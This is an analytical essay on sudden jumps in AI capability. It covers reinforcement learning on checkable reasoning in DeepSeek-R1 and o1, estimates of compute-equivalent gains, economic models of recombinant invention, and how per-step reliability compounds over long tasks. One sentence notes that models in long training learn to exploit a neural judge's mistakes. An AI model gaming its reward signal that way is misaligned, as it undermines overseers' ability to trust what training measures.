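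A reasoning model joins a pretrained language model, reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, and long written reasoning before each answer. Researchers had already used most of these ingredients separately or in cruder combinations. Davidson and colleagues surveyed many of them in December 2023, nine months before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. They found that techniques applied after pre-training usually cost less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, while most gave a compute-equivalent gain above 5. Four of them are close relatives of what came next:

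| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pre-training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | Over 9 on several benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a trained verifier | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training the verifier on human checks of each step, not just the final answer | About 8 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.001% | Unchanged |
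| Training a model on its own programming solutions after running them to check them | Over 22 on a programming benchmark | 0.04% | Unchanged |

These figures are rough, and a high one can mean that extra compute does little to raise the benchmark score. For example, Google's Minerva combined training on carefully cleaned scientific papers with majority voting, in which a model answers a question many times and submits the most common answer. One estimate put its gain on a mathematics benchmark at a factor of 1.2 million, which Davidson and colleagues considered implausible. They suspected that combining several techniques for the same task would give much less than the product of their gains, but had too little data to test this.

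OpenAI published few details of how it trained o1. The first full account of a comparable method came four months later from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started with a mixture-of-experts model of 671 billion parameters, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. For each training question, the model wrote 16 separate answers, with its reasoning before each one. A simple program compared the final answer with the known solution or, for programming questions, ran the code on test cases. Each answer then received a score relative to the others:

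A_i = (r_i − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, ignoring a reward for using the right format. If 2 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each correct answer scores about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. Training then makes the reasoning in the correct answers more likely and the reasoning in the wrong ones less likely, without anyone showing the model how to reason during this stage.

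After 10,400 such steps, the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers had grown much longer, and it had begun to check its work and try alternative approaches. The answers from this version, R1-Zero, were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek added written examples and further training to make the final model, R1, which scored 79.8 per cent, compared with 79.2 for OpenAI's o1.

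The simpler methods scored far lower than R1. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model without reasoning training, scored 9.3 per cent, and only 13.4 per cent with a majority vote over 64 attempts. Guo and colleagues explain that separate attempts cannot build on one another, whereas a single long chain of reasoning can correct an earlier mistake. Majority voting still helped when combined with reasoning training, raising R1's score from 79.8 to 86.7 per cent.

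### Why the parts waited for each other

The formula for the relative score shows why reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. If all 16 answers are wrong, they have the same reward, and the model learns nothing about which reasoning works. With a 15.6 per cent chance of success on each attempt, at least one of 16 answers will be right 93 per cent of the time. That figure drops to 15 per cent if the chance of success is 1 per cent, and to under 2 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent. Almost all of a weak model's training compute would thus go to groups of answers from which it learns nothing, although real questions vary in difficulty, so a model with a low average may still solve the easy ones.

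DeepSeek's early experiments fit this explanation. The team first tried reinforcement learning on a model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion, but neither improved meaningfully on the AIME. As their answers grew longer, they became repetitive instead of more accurate. Models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters improved substantially. Pre-training on the right material can apparently make up for some of the missing size. A 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that specialised in mathematics reached 22.3 per cent after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9 per cent for the ordinary version tuned to follow instructions.

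This experiment also supports the claim that reinforcement learning can develop this kind of reasoning without examples from an earlier reasoning model. DeepSeek's large model might have picked up some of its reasoning from OpenAI's models, because web pages in its pre-training data contained many answers they had written. Alibaba released the mathematics model before o1 came out, so it could not have learned from o1's outputs. It still improved with reinforcement learning, though its final score was far below R1's.

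Long reasoning needed reinforcement learning too. A prompt can ask a model to think step by step, but it does not teach the model which lines of thought lead to correct answers or when to abandon one. The model also needed a high limit on answer length. DeepSeek initially limited each answer to 32,768 tokens. When it doubled the limit after 8,200 training steps, answer length and scores both rose sharply. Most older models could not have written answers that long, because they could read and write only a few thousand tokens at a time.

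The combination depended on checkable answers. DeepSeek judged the reasoning with fixed rules instead of a neural network, because during long training a model learns to exploit a neural judge's mistakes. Fixed rules are much harder to exploit, but they work only where a program can recognise a correct answer. Large software projects can be checked with tests, but the tests took so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such projects, and R1 was not much better at them than the company's ordinary model.

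Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on written reasoning with checkable answers was probably the largest single leap in AI performance in recent years. It may also be an example of the pattern Brundage described in Go, where a workable combination produced large first results because its components had improved before anyone combined them at full scale.

### How large the gain was

About a year after o1's release, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much pre-training compute the new method was worth. They fitted an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models plotted against pre-training compute. To get the compute-equivalent gain, they found the compute at which this curve reaches o1's score and compared it with GPT-4o's pre-training compute, since they assumed o1 was built from GPT-4o.

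On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the gain was about 9. The calculation was repeated on two mathematics benchmarks and with other versions of o1 and o3. Another comparison, between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assumed that the newer model was essentially the older one with reasoning training. Across all comparisons, the gain ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20 per cent to the training compute.

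Users can switch off extended thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so Ho and Berg could estimate how much of the gain came from better training and how much from longer thinking. Extended thinking multiplied the number of tokens in each answer by 10 to 20. Better training and longer thinking contributed about equally on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold gain would consist of two factors of roughly 3. But even with extended thinking off, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so some of the gain credited to training came from longer answers. Longer thinking probably contributed more than half of the gain.

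The estimate has other weaknesses. Few models have both a known amount of training compute and scores on these benchmarks, and the pairing of ordinary and reasoning models is partly guesswork. For example, o3 may have started from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Some models may also have been trained on the test questions. Ho and Berg ignored other algorithmic progress, which probably made the estimate too low. Newer GPT models had better algorithms as well as more compute, so the fitted curve rises too steeply and understates the compute an ordinary model would need to match o1. At the upper end of the range, the equivalent training run might be impossible because there is not enough text for it.

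The gain also varied widely between tasks. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on competition mathematics as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models scored higher on most benchmarks in Epoch's collection, usually by more than 5 percentage points, but showed essentially no improvement on about 10 per cent. Scores barely rose on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative writing. OpenAI had reported little improvement from o1-preview in personal writing and editing.

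Ho and Berg suspect that performance improves most on tasks whose answers a program can easily check, since this gives a clear signal for training. Benchmarks contain an unusually high share of such tasks, so they may exaggerate the gain for ordinary work. This explanation is incomplete, because reasoning models also did well on AidanBench, a test of open-ended creative answers. Even o3-mini beat the non-reasoning model GPT-4.5 there, although GPT-4.5 is known for good writing and was probably trained on more compute. The faster rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2024 is therefore an average of very unequal gains.

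### Language models, search and proof checking

DeepSeek also tried to bring AlphaGo's tree search into its reasoning model, but failed. The model divided its answers into steps, and a value network estimated which partial answers were worth continuing. A text can continue in far more ways than a game of Go, and when the team limited the number of continuations, the model got stuck on mediocre solutions. The team also could not train a value network good enough to guide the search.

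Formal mathematics makes this combination easier. In a proof language such as Lean, mathematicians write each step in a form that a computer can verify. Checking only the final answer rewards a model even if it got there by luck or faulty reasoning, but having people check every step takes a lot of work. A dataset described by Davidson and colleagues contains 800,000 such human judgements, which would take over a thousand hours at five seconds each. A proof checker verifies each step automatically and rejects wrong steps, however persuasive they seem.

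Google DeepMind used this approach in AlphaProof, which it announced in July 2024 and described in *Nature* in November 2025. A language model first translated about a million mathematics problems from ordinary language into Lean, because mathematicians had written far too few formal problems to train on. A second network then searched for proofs or disproofs. Lean checked each attempt, and AlphaZero's learning algorithm trained the second network on the successful ones so that it could attempt harder problems.

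At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, it scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Humans had translated the problems into the formal language Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had nine hours. For the 2025 Olympiad, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI developed more general techniques for training language models on tasks that are hard to verify. Language models could therefore go beyond problems with a simple final answer without relying on proof checking.

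### Whether anyone could have foreseen the combinations

In both cases, a weak version of the combination existed first. Go researchers had guided tree search with learned policies and value functions, but these were shallow models or weighted sums of features. Others had trained deep networks to choose Go moves without any search. One such network won 11 per cent of its games against the program Pachi, while AlphaGo's self-trained policy network, also without search, won 85 per cent. By January 2016, shortly before DeepMind announced its result, a version of Zen had briefly reached a high amateur rank, reportedly by adding neural networks. Facebook's program had risen two or three ranks within a few months in the same way.

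Reasoning models had similar predecessors. A 2022 method called STaR repeatedly trained a model on its own written reasoning that had led to correct answers. Other researchers did the same with programming solutions that passed automatic checks, as described in the survey by Davidson and colleagues. Davidson and colleagues predicted that developers would keep finding such techniques and combining them in new ways, and advised them to leave a safety margin when testing models for dangerous abilities. They did not predict how large the gain would be, and noted that nobody knew how the benefits changed with training compute.

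These signs are easier to recognise afterwards. DeepSeek also had good reasons to expect success from tree search and from rewarding individual steps of reasoning, but neither worked well enough to keep. A forecaster who expected a jump from every promising combination would raise many false alarms. Even a forecaster who expected AlphaGo's methods to carry over to language models would have been only partly right, because reinforcement learning carried over but search did not, at least in DeepSeek's experiments.

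Some forecasts of when computers would play superhuman Go were more accurate than AlphaGo's reputation as a surprise suggests. Rémi Coulom, the developer of Crazy Stone, had expected it to take another ten years, and press reports often repeated this figure. But Brundage points out that in 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was about a year too early. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, an expert on game-playing programs, predicted that it would take at most five years. Yamashita's extrapolation gave nearly the right year without predicting the method, but this was partly luck, because progress slowed after 2011 and an updated extrapolation would have given a later date.

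For combinations that include reinforcement learning, forecasters can measure how often an existing model succeeds when it has many attempts, which is more specific evidence than a trend. If the model rarely solves a problem at the first attempt but often solves it within a hundred, and a program can recognise the correct solutions, then training can reinforce them. Such evidence existed in 2021. In the experiment behind the verifier figure in Davidson and colleagues' survey, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a verifier chose one. This beat a model with 175 billion parameters that gave a single answer. The small model must often have produced correct solutions to problems it could not reliably solve in one attempt. Training on checkable answers later made many such occasional successes reliable.

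## What theories of recombination predict

AlphaGo and the reasoning models are successes, so they are weak evidence of how often combining two methods works. Economists and complexity researchers who have studied recombination in inventions of every kind start from the number of possible combinations. A set of n methods contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 methods make 45 pairs and 100 methods make 4,950. The number of larger groups grows even faster, and 100 methods make 161,700 groups of three. If even a small, fixed share of combinations worked, and each success became a component for further combinations, invention would keep accelerating. Theorists disagree mainly about what holds invention back.

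### Weitzman's limit on testing

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared research to the work of an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to breed new ones. Each successful new variety can become a parent of later ones. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates the model with 100 ideas. Suppose that in each period researchers test every pair they have not tried before, and that 1 per cent of the pairs give a useful new idea (rounded down):

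| Period | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test | Useful new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | 15,720 |
| 6 | 17,591 | 153 million | 1.5 million |

The stock of ideas grows by about half in each of the first few periods, then more than ninefold in period 5. But if each test cost $1 million, the entire US economy of 2020 could have paid for only 21 million tests in a year. That would be enough to test every pair in period 5 but only a seventh of the pairs in period 6, so researchers would find about 210,000 useful ideas instead of 1.5 million. From then on, the number of discoveries depends on the testing budget rather than the number of ideas available to combine. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is less our ability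 to generate ideas than our ability to process them into usable form. If an economy spends a steady share of its income on testing, it grows exponentially.

This result depends on the success rate staying at 1 per cent. Growth can stop if ideas become harder to combine as they get more complex, or accelerate without limit if they become easier to combine. Weitzman described the conditions for each case but could not establish which one holds.

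In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) gives each combination of ingredients a productivity drawn at random from a probability distribution, rather than assuming that an idea is either useful or useless. Only a combination better than the current best counts as progress. With a standard normal distribution (the bell curve), one new combination in two beats a current best of 0, one in six beats a current best of 1, and fewer than one in 3 million beats a current best of 5. The best of K draws is roughly √(2 ln K). If researchers can consider every possible combination of n ingredients, K is about 2^n and the best result is about 1.2√n. Doubling productivity then takes four times as many ingredients, even though the number of combinations grows exponentially with n. The growing number of combinations and the growing difficulty of improvement offset each other, so productivity grows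 at a steady exponential rate if the number of ingredients grows exponentially.

Jones's model assumes that researchers can identify the promising combinations without spending resources to test them all. That would take remarkably good judgement, since just 266 ingredients can be combined in about as many ways as there are atoms in the observable universe. Progress in the model would be slower if every test used resources.

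### Logic circuits that evolved in bursts

In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004; journal version 2006), Arthur and Polak simulated recombination with logic circuits. The simulation starts with one component, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both its inputs are 1. At each step, the program wires together up to 12 existing components at random and compares the result with a list of useful functions, such as adding two numbers. If the new circuit comes closer to one of these functions than any existing circuit, or does the same job at lower cost, the program keeps it as a component for later circuits.

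Within 250,000 steps, the program found circuits that add two 4-bit numbers. With a shorter list of goals, chosen to help with addition, it found an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. A circuit with 16 inputs and 9 outputs, like the 8-bit adder, can compute any of more than 10^177,554 functions, so purely random search would have had practically no chance of finding the right one. The program succeeded by reusing simpler circuits that already served a purpose. When Arthur and Polak removed one intermediate goal, a circuit that adds two bits and a carried bit, the program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps.

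Progress came in bursts. After the program found a circuit for OR, it soon found versions with three, four and five inputs. A few components became parts of many later circuits, while most had little further use. A trend fitted to a quiet period would not have predicted the burst that followed the next key component.

Arthur and Polak's simulation worked because large adder circuits contain smaller ones. When they set random functions as goals, the program often could not reach them from its usual intermediate steps. Recombination can build complex things quickly only if the problem divides into parts that are useful on their own.

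### The adjacent possible and its sudden rise

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman calls everything that lies one step beyond what already exists the adjacent possible. Each new thing brings others within reach. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, analyse a formula for this process, named after the theory of the adjacent possible:

M_next = M(1 − μ) + the sum, over all group sizes i from 2 to M, of α_i × (number of groups of i things among M)

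M is the number of things that exist now, μ is the share of them that disappears in each step, and α_i is the share of groups of size i that yields something new. If α is the same for every group size, each step adds α(2^M − M − 1) new things. Starting from two things, with α = 1 and no losses, M goes from 2 to 3, 7, 127 and then about 10^38.

With a smaller α, M barely grows for a long time before the same explosion. If the process starts with two items, the explosion comes at step 85 when α is 0.01 and at step 7,800 when α is 0.0001. Each new item at least doubles the number of possible combinations, because it can replace an existing item in any of them. If the first new item takes T steps, the next takes at most T/2, the one after that at most T/4, and so on. These waiting times add up to at most 2T, so in a continuous-time version M becomes infinite at a finite date.

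In a variant that is especially hard to forecast, Cortês and colleagues let each item also give rise to new ones by itself, at a rate of 1 per cent per step, and made combination extremely rare (α = 10^−6). The number of items, M, grows almost perfectly exponentially for about 210 steps, from 2 to about 17, and then explodes. A forecaster looking at the earlier curve would see essentially no sign of the explosion, and could calculate its date only by already knowing α.

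*A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar equation to explain the Industrial Revolution. In the model, people modify single goods or combine up to four, as when inventors combined the glider and the internal combustion engine to make the airplane. If the chance of success is constant and very low, the variety of goods barely changes for thousands of years and then shoots up. Koppl and colleagues therefore argue that the takeoff needed no special cause, such as English institutions or religion. Their model roughly reproduces world output since AD 1, but they chose its parameters to do so, and it starts with only 50 or 88 types of goods. Many other accelerating processes would produce a similar curve.

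The equation also fits later history poorly. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that output per person has grown at a fairly constant rate for the past century, whereas the equation implies an ever steeper rise. The equation leaves out the number of inventors and the budget for testing, so nothing in it slows the explosion. Cortês and colleagues suggest adding a limit on the number of inventors but leave this for future work. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) mentions models in which inventions age, which in some cases prevents the explosion. The adjacent possible therefore describes how many options exist better than it describes how fast anyone can use them.

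### Components that become useful late

In these models, one component is as good as another. Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2016), in *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, show why the value of a component depends on what else is available. They define its usefulness as the number of products that someone can make with it but could not make without it. A product with s components needs s − 1 others besides the one in question. If a collection grows from n to n′ components, the expected number of such products therefore grows by a factor of about

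(n′/n)^(s−1)

Suppose component A appears in ten products with two parts each, and component B appears in one product with five parts. If the collection of components triples, the expected number of products containing A rises from 10 to 30, while the number containing B rises from 1 to 81.

Fink and colleagues found such reversals in a collection of 56,498 recipes with 381 ingredients. Cayenne appears in 7,950 of the recipes and cocoa in 4,801, so cayenne is more useful in a full kitchen. But cayenne recipes have 10.6 ingredients on average, while cocoa recipes have 7.2. With a third of the ingredients, a cook can make about 86 of the cocoa recipes (1.8 per cent) but only about 40 of the cayenne recipes (0.5 per cent).

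They also compared two strategies for building a collection of components. A short-sighted strategy always adds the component that allows the most new products now, and a far-sighted one adds the component that will be most useful later. In cooking, each strategy led by about a factor of two at some stage. Among 1,158 software products built from 993 development tools, the short-sighted strategy led about tenfold at first but later fell behind. For letters and English words, the two strategies were almost identical because the most useful letters hardly change as the collection grows.

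Reinforcement learning on written reasoning looks like one of these late components, since it achieved little with small models. Forecasters could use the formula to look for others by checking which methods appear mainly in systems with many parts. However, the formula requires a fixed list of products that work, whereas researchers discover the list as they go. It also counts trivial and valuable products equally.

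### Evidence from patents

Patents provide the longest record of what inventors have combined. The US patent office labels each one with codes for the technologies it uses, so a patent with several codes documents a combination. Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015), in *Invention as a combinatorial process*, used these codes to analyse US patents from 1790 to 2010. Klein (2015), in *Schumpeterian Recombination and Scientific Progress*, quotes their main finding that the introduction of new technologies has slowed sharply, while new combinations of existing ones have continued to appear. Weitzman's theory predicts this pattern. Clancy (2018), in *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009*, is less optimistic. Since the 1950s, patents have made fewer and fewer novel connections between technologies, and inventors may exhaust the supply of good combinations unless new connections replenish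 it.

*Scientific Creativity* cites an analysis of 100 great discoveries and 100 historic inventions in which every one could count as a combination. Failed inventions are combinations too, so such studies cannot show that combining makes an invention succeed, and knowing that something is a combination predicts little. A better test is whether new or unusual combinations do better than familiar ones.

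New combinations may do worse on average. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) report in *Bridging Distant Ideas* that a 2001 patent study by Lee Fleming found inventions with new components or new combinations to be less useful on average, but more varied in usefulness. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), however, say in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* that the same study linked wider recombination to more citations. Both summaries could be right, because a combination can span many fields without being new. Li and colleagues also describe an analysis of over 500,000 patents in which wider recombination was associated with greater variation in citations.

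For forecasting jumps, the variation in value matters more than the average. Suppose familiar combinations have an average value of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and new ones have an average of 8 with a standard deviation of 4. If both follow a bell curve, a new combination is 17 times as likely as a familiar one to exceed 16 (2.3 per cent against 0.13 per cent).

### Combining ideas and replacing them

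The largest test concerns scientific papers. In *Innovation by Displacement* (2025), Li, Lin and Wu analysed 41 million papers from 1965 to 2024, using two measures. Atypicality is high if a paper cites pairs of journals that other papers rarely cite together, which indicates wide recombination. Disruption measures whether later researchers cite the paper instead of the work it built on:

D = (N_a − N_b)/(N_a + N_b + N_c)

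N_a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N_b the number that cite both, and N_c the number that cite only the references. D is 1 if a paper has completely replaced its predecessors and −1 if every later paper that cites it also cites them. As a check, 20 scientists nominated papers that had either broken with earlier work or developed it further. The average D was 0.21 for the first kind and −0.011 for the second.

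Papers with more atypical references tended to be less disruptive, in every broad field, period and team size. The number of highly disruptive papers has stayed about constant since 1965, while the number of highly atypical ones has grown rapidly. Li and colleagues explain that a new idea replaces an old one by doing the same job better, and an idea that joins distant fields usually does a different job. Their example from AI is the transformer, which displaced the LSTM and whose paper has a disruption score (D) of 0.46. Among highly cited papers, those that introduced methods were more disruptive on average than those that introduced theories (mean D of 0.032 against 0.013). This is relevant to machine learning because most of its advances are methods.

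The measure itself may create part of this pattern. Later papers are more likely to cite something from a longer reference list, which lowers D even if the idea is the same. Li and colleagues tried to rule out differences between scientists by comparing 2,461 pairs of versions of the same work, and found that D fell as the references became more atypical. But authors often add references when they revise, and in one example the list grew from 11 to 47. The atypicality measure also suits machine learning poorly, because it uses journals. Li and colleagues could not give a reliable score for the transformer paper, which mostly cites conference papers.

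A method can both combine existing parts and replace a rival, so the negative correlation does not rule out jumps caused by recombination. It suggests that a forecaster who looks only for surprising links between distant fields will miss many jumps, because a better solution to a familiar problem can matter more.

### Predicting combinations from the language of patents

If new technology comes from existing components, a forecaster might predict which ones inventors will join next. Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models*, using 1.3 million European patents and 7,200 technology codes. They added each code as a new word to the vocabulary of BERT, an early language model, and trained BERT to fill in missing words and codes in patent texts. The resulting model, TechToken, represents each code in each patent as a list of numbers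 that reflects the code's context. Two codes have similar lists if they appear in similar contexts, even if no patent has contained both.

In the main test, the team used patents from 2019 to 2023 to rank pairs of codes that had never appeared together, then checked the ranking against patents from 2024. To exclude accidental pairings, they counted a pair as combined only if its codes appeared together far more often than chance would explain, which was true of at most one candidate in 20,000. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair that combined ranks above a randomly chosen pair that did not, which is 0.5 for guessing.

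| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| BERT version for patents, without further training | 0.68–0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, trained further on patents | 0.83–0.86 |
| TechToken | 0.94 |

TechToken did much better than a model about 25 times its size, but an AUC of 0.94 is less impressive when successes are so rare. An earlier test period had about 20 million candidate pairs and 1,000 successes. At that AUC, an average of about 1.2 million unsuccessful pairs would rank above each successful one. The ranking narrows the search considerably but would still leave far too many candidates to test.

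The timing is even less certain. In 2006, pairs of technologies that would first combine in 2023 were already more similar than random pairs, and their similarity rose gradually afterwards. A signal that lasts almost 20 years helps identify which technologies might combine, but is little help in predicting the year. TechToken also covers only pairs, misses combinations within a single code, and predicts how often inventors will use a combination, not how much it will improve anything.

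### What carries over to machine learning

Weitzman's limit applies directly, because testing a combination of training methods means training a model. Testing all 4,950 pairs of 100 methods at 10^20 FLOP each would take about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly as much as training Chinchilla. Testing every group of three would take over 30 times as much. Even then, the tests could miss a method whose advantage appears only in larger runs. Developers therefore have to rely on judgement about which combinations to try, and more published methods will not speed them up much unless they can also run more experiments or choose better ones. (AI systems that design and run experiments could relax both limits.)

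The number of pairs of methods overstates how many real combinations there are, because some methods are alternatives, such as two ways of encoding a token's position, and many others overlap. Failed experiments in the nanoGPT speedrun suggest that most of the remaining combinations fail or make no measurable difference.

Algorithmic progress also shows no sign yet of the explosion that the TAP equation predicts. The 2024 study of language models found no strong evidence that this progress sped up between 2012 and 2023, although researchers published many new methods in those years. The faster rise in capability scores since 2024 coincided with one successful combination, reasoning training, and looks more like a burst in Arthur and Polak's simulation. Their result about intermediate goals also applies to AI. Developers can build towards a distant capability more easily if simpler versions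 of it are already useful and a program can check them.

Jones's bell curve is harder to apply, because a bell curve fitted to the many small gains in the speedrun would make the speedrun's sixfold record practically impossible. If the value of combinations in machine learning has a much longer upper tail, rare large jumps will account for a substantial share of progress, and the number of untested combinations will not help predict when the next jump will come.

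## How smooth gains turn into sudden abilities

Capability can jump without any new method. A developer can enlarge a familiar design, see the loss fall along its usual curve, and still get a model that does something its predecessor almost never managed. One common reason is that useful tasks take many steps, and a single mistake can spoil the result.

### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose a task has 50 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time has a 0.9^50 chance of completing the task, or about 0.5 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, the chance is 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent. A test of single steps would show a gain of nine points, while the model would go from almost always failing the whole task to completing it more often than not.

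The same arithmetic connects success to loss. If the loss on a step is the negative logarithm of the probability of getting it right, the chance of completing n steps is e^(−n × loss). Suppose that each tenfold increase in training compute halves this loss:

| Training compute | Loss per step | Success on one step | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 82% | 0.005% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.7% |
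| 100 | 0.05 | 95% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 97.5% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 0.0125 | 98.8% | 54% |

The loss falls by the same proportion from each row to the next, with no new algorithm. The rise from under 1 per cent to 29 per cent takes a hundredfold increase in compute, so it looks abrupt mainly on a graph with few models. That increase can still happen quickly: if training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve 3- to 10-fold a year, effective compute grows a hundredfold in 14 to 20 months.

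Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation round. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps H that it can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

With the required success rate s at 50 per cent, the time horizon H is about 7 steps when the per-step success rate p is 90 per cent, 69 when it is 99 per cent and 693 when it is 99.9 per cent. A model's time horizon can therefore keep doubling while its gains on single steps shrink. To go from 32 steps to 64 and then 128, it has to improve from 97.9 per cent per step to 98.9 and then 99.5. A benchmark of short questions would show progress slowing down even as the time horizon grew exponentially.

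### Dependent steps and repaired mistakes

The calculation assumes that each step has the same chance of success whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a deliberately simple task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even for the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a faultless run had fallen below 50 per cent by turn 15. With a constant 99 per cent chance of success per turn, it would not have fallen that low until turn 69.

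Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. When the team planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on turn 100 fell as the share of wrong totals rose. Larger models handled long records better, but the planted errors hurt them just as much. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not affected. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect of earlier mistakes in a programming agent based on GPT-4, which eventually succeeded with 90.5 per cent of its code edits, but with only 57.2 per cent after a failed edit.

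Tasks also differ in difficulty, which makes it hard to infer from test results how the risk of failure changes during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that METR's data roughly fit a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time. An agent would then have a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the probability of success. The horizon for 80 per cent success would be about a third of the horizon for 50 per cent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that it was smaller, between a sixth and a quarter. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on.

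*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves of success against task length cannot show whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. Suppose an agent's success rate halves with every 10 minutes of task length on half of all tasks, and with every 1,000 minutes on the rest. Its overall success rate falls from 100 to 75 per cent over the first 10 minutes, but only from 52 to 48 per cent between 40 and 80 minutes. The risk seems to decline, although it is constant within every task, because nearly all the longer tasks the agent completes are of the easier kind. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao also found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same first steps. Much of this effect came from the longer lists of data in the prompt.

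The mix of easy and hard tasks matters most for forecasting. Models become able to do different tasks at different times, so the average score on a varied benchmark rises more gradually than the jump from 0.5 to 61 per cent.

The ability to check its own work has a larger effect on a system's success. If a system repairs half of its mistakes before they do harm, its reliability per step rises from 90 to 95 per cent, and its success rate over 50 steps rises from 0.5 to 8 per cent. If it repairs nine in ten, reliability per step rises to 99 per cent and the success rate to 61 per cent. Better checking can therefore produce a jump in capability even if the system's first attempts do not improve.

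Voting is one way to check each step. Suppose a system samples answers to a step until one answer has three votes. If each sample is right 90 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the chosen answer is right at least 99.1 per cent of the time, so the system gets through 50 steps without an error at least 65 per cent of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used voting of this kind on the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle and completed more than a million steps without a mistake. The method suits tasks that divide into small steps whose answers a program can compare, and few office jobs consist of such steps.

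Agents are much worse at checking ordinary work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents on tasks done by typing commands. The agents tried to verify over 99 per cent of their finished solutions, but missed many errors and repaired only 49 per cent of those they correctly detected. Their checking also improves more slowly than their work. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, a 2026 benchmark of computer-use agents, success from a clean start rose from 5 per cent for an older open model to 85 per cent for GPT 5.5. The share of their own hidden errors that agents noticed rose by only 17.5 percentage points, to at most 38 per cent.

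Agents that fix only some of their mistakes may do little better than agents that fix none. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs in which an agent had made at least one error. Agents completed the task in 60 per cent of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18 per cent where they recovered from some and 21 per cent where they recovered from none. These are correlations, and harder tasks may cause both more errors and fewer recoveries. But the results are consistent with tasks in which every step must succeed, although agents sometimes completed the task despite an uncorrected error.

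### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper collected dozens of examples from published results. GPT-3 models could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until training compute reached 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and four- or five-digit numbers required 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing.

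Scaling overcame some failures that had looked permanent. Neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla beat chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was to blame, but Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, later beat chance without the changes they had suggested. Scale also affected whether some techniques worked. For example, asking a model to reason step by step helped with mathematical word problems only above about 10^23 training FLOP.

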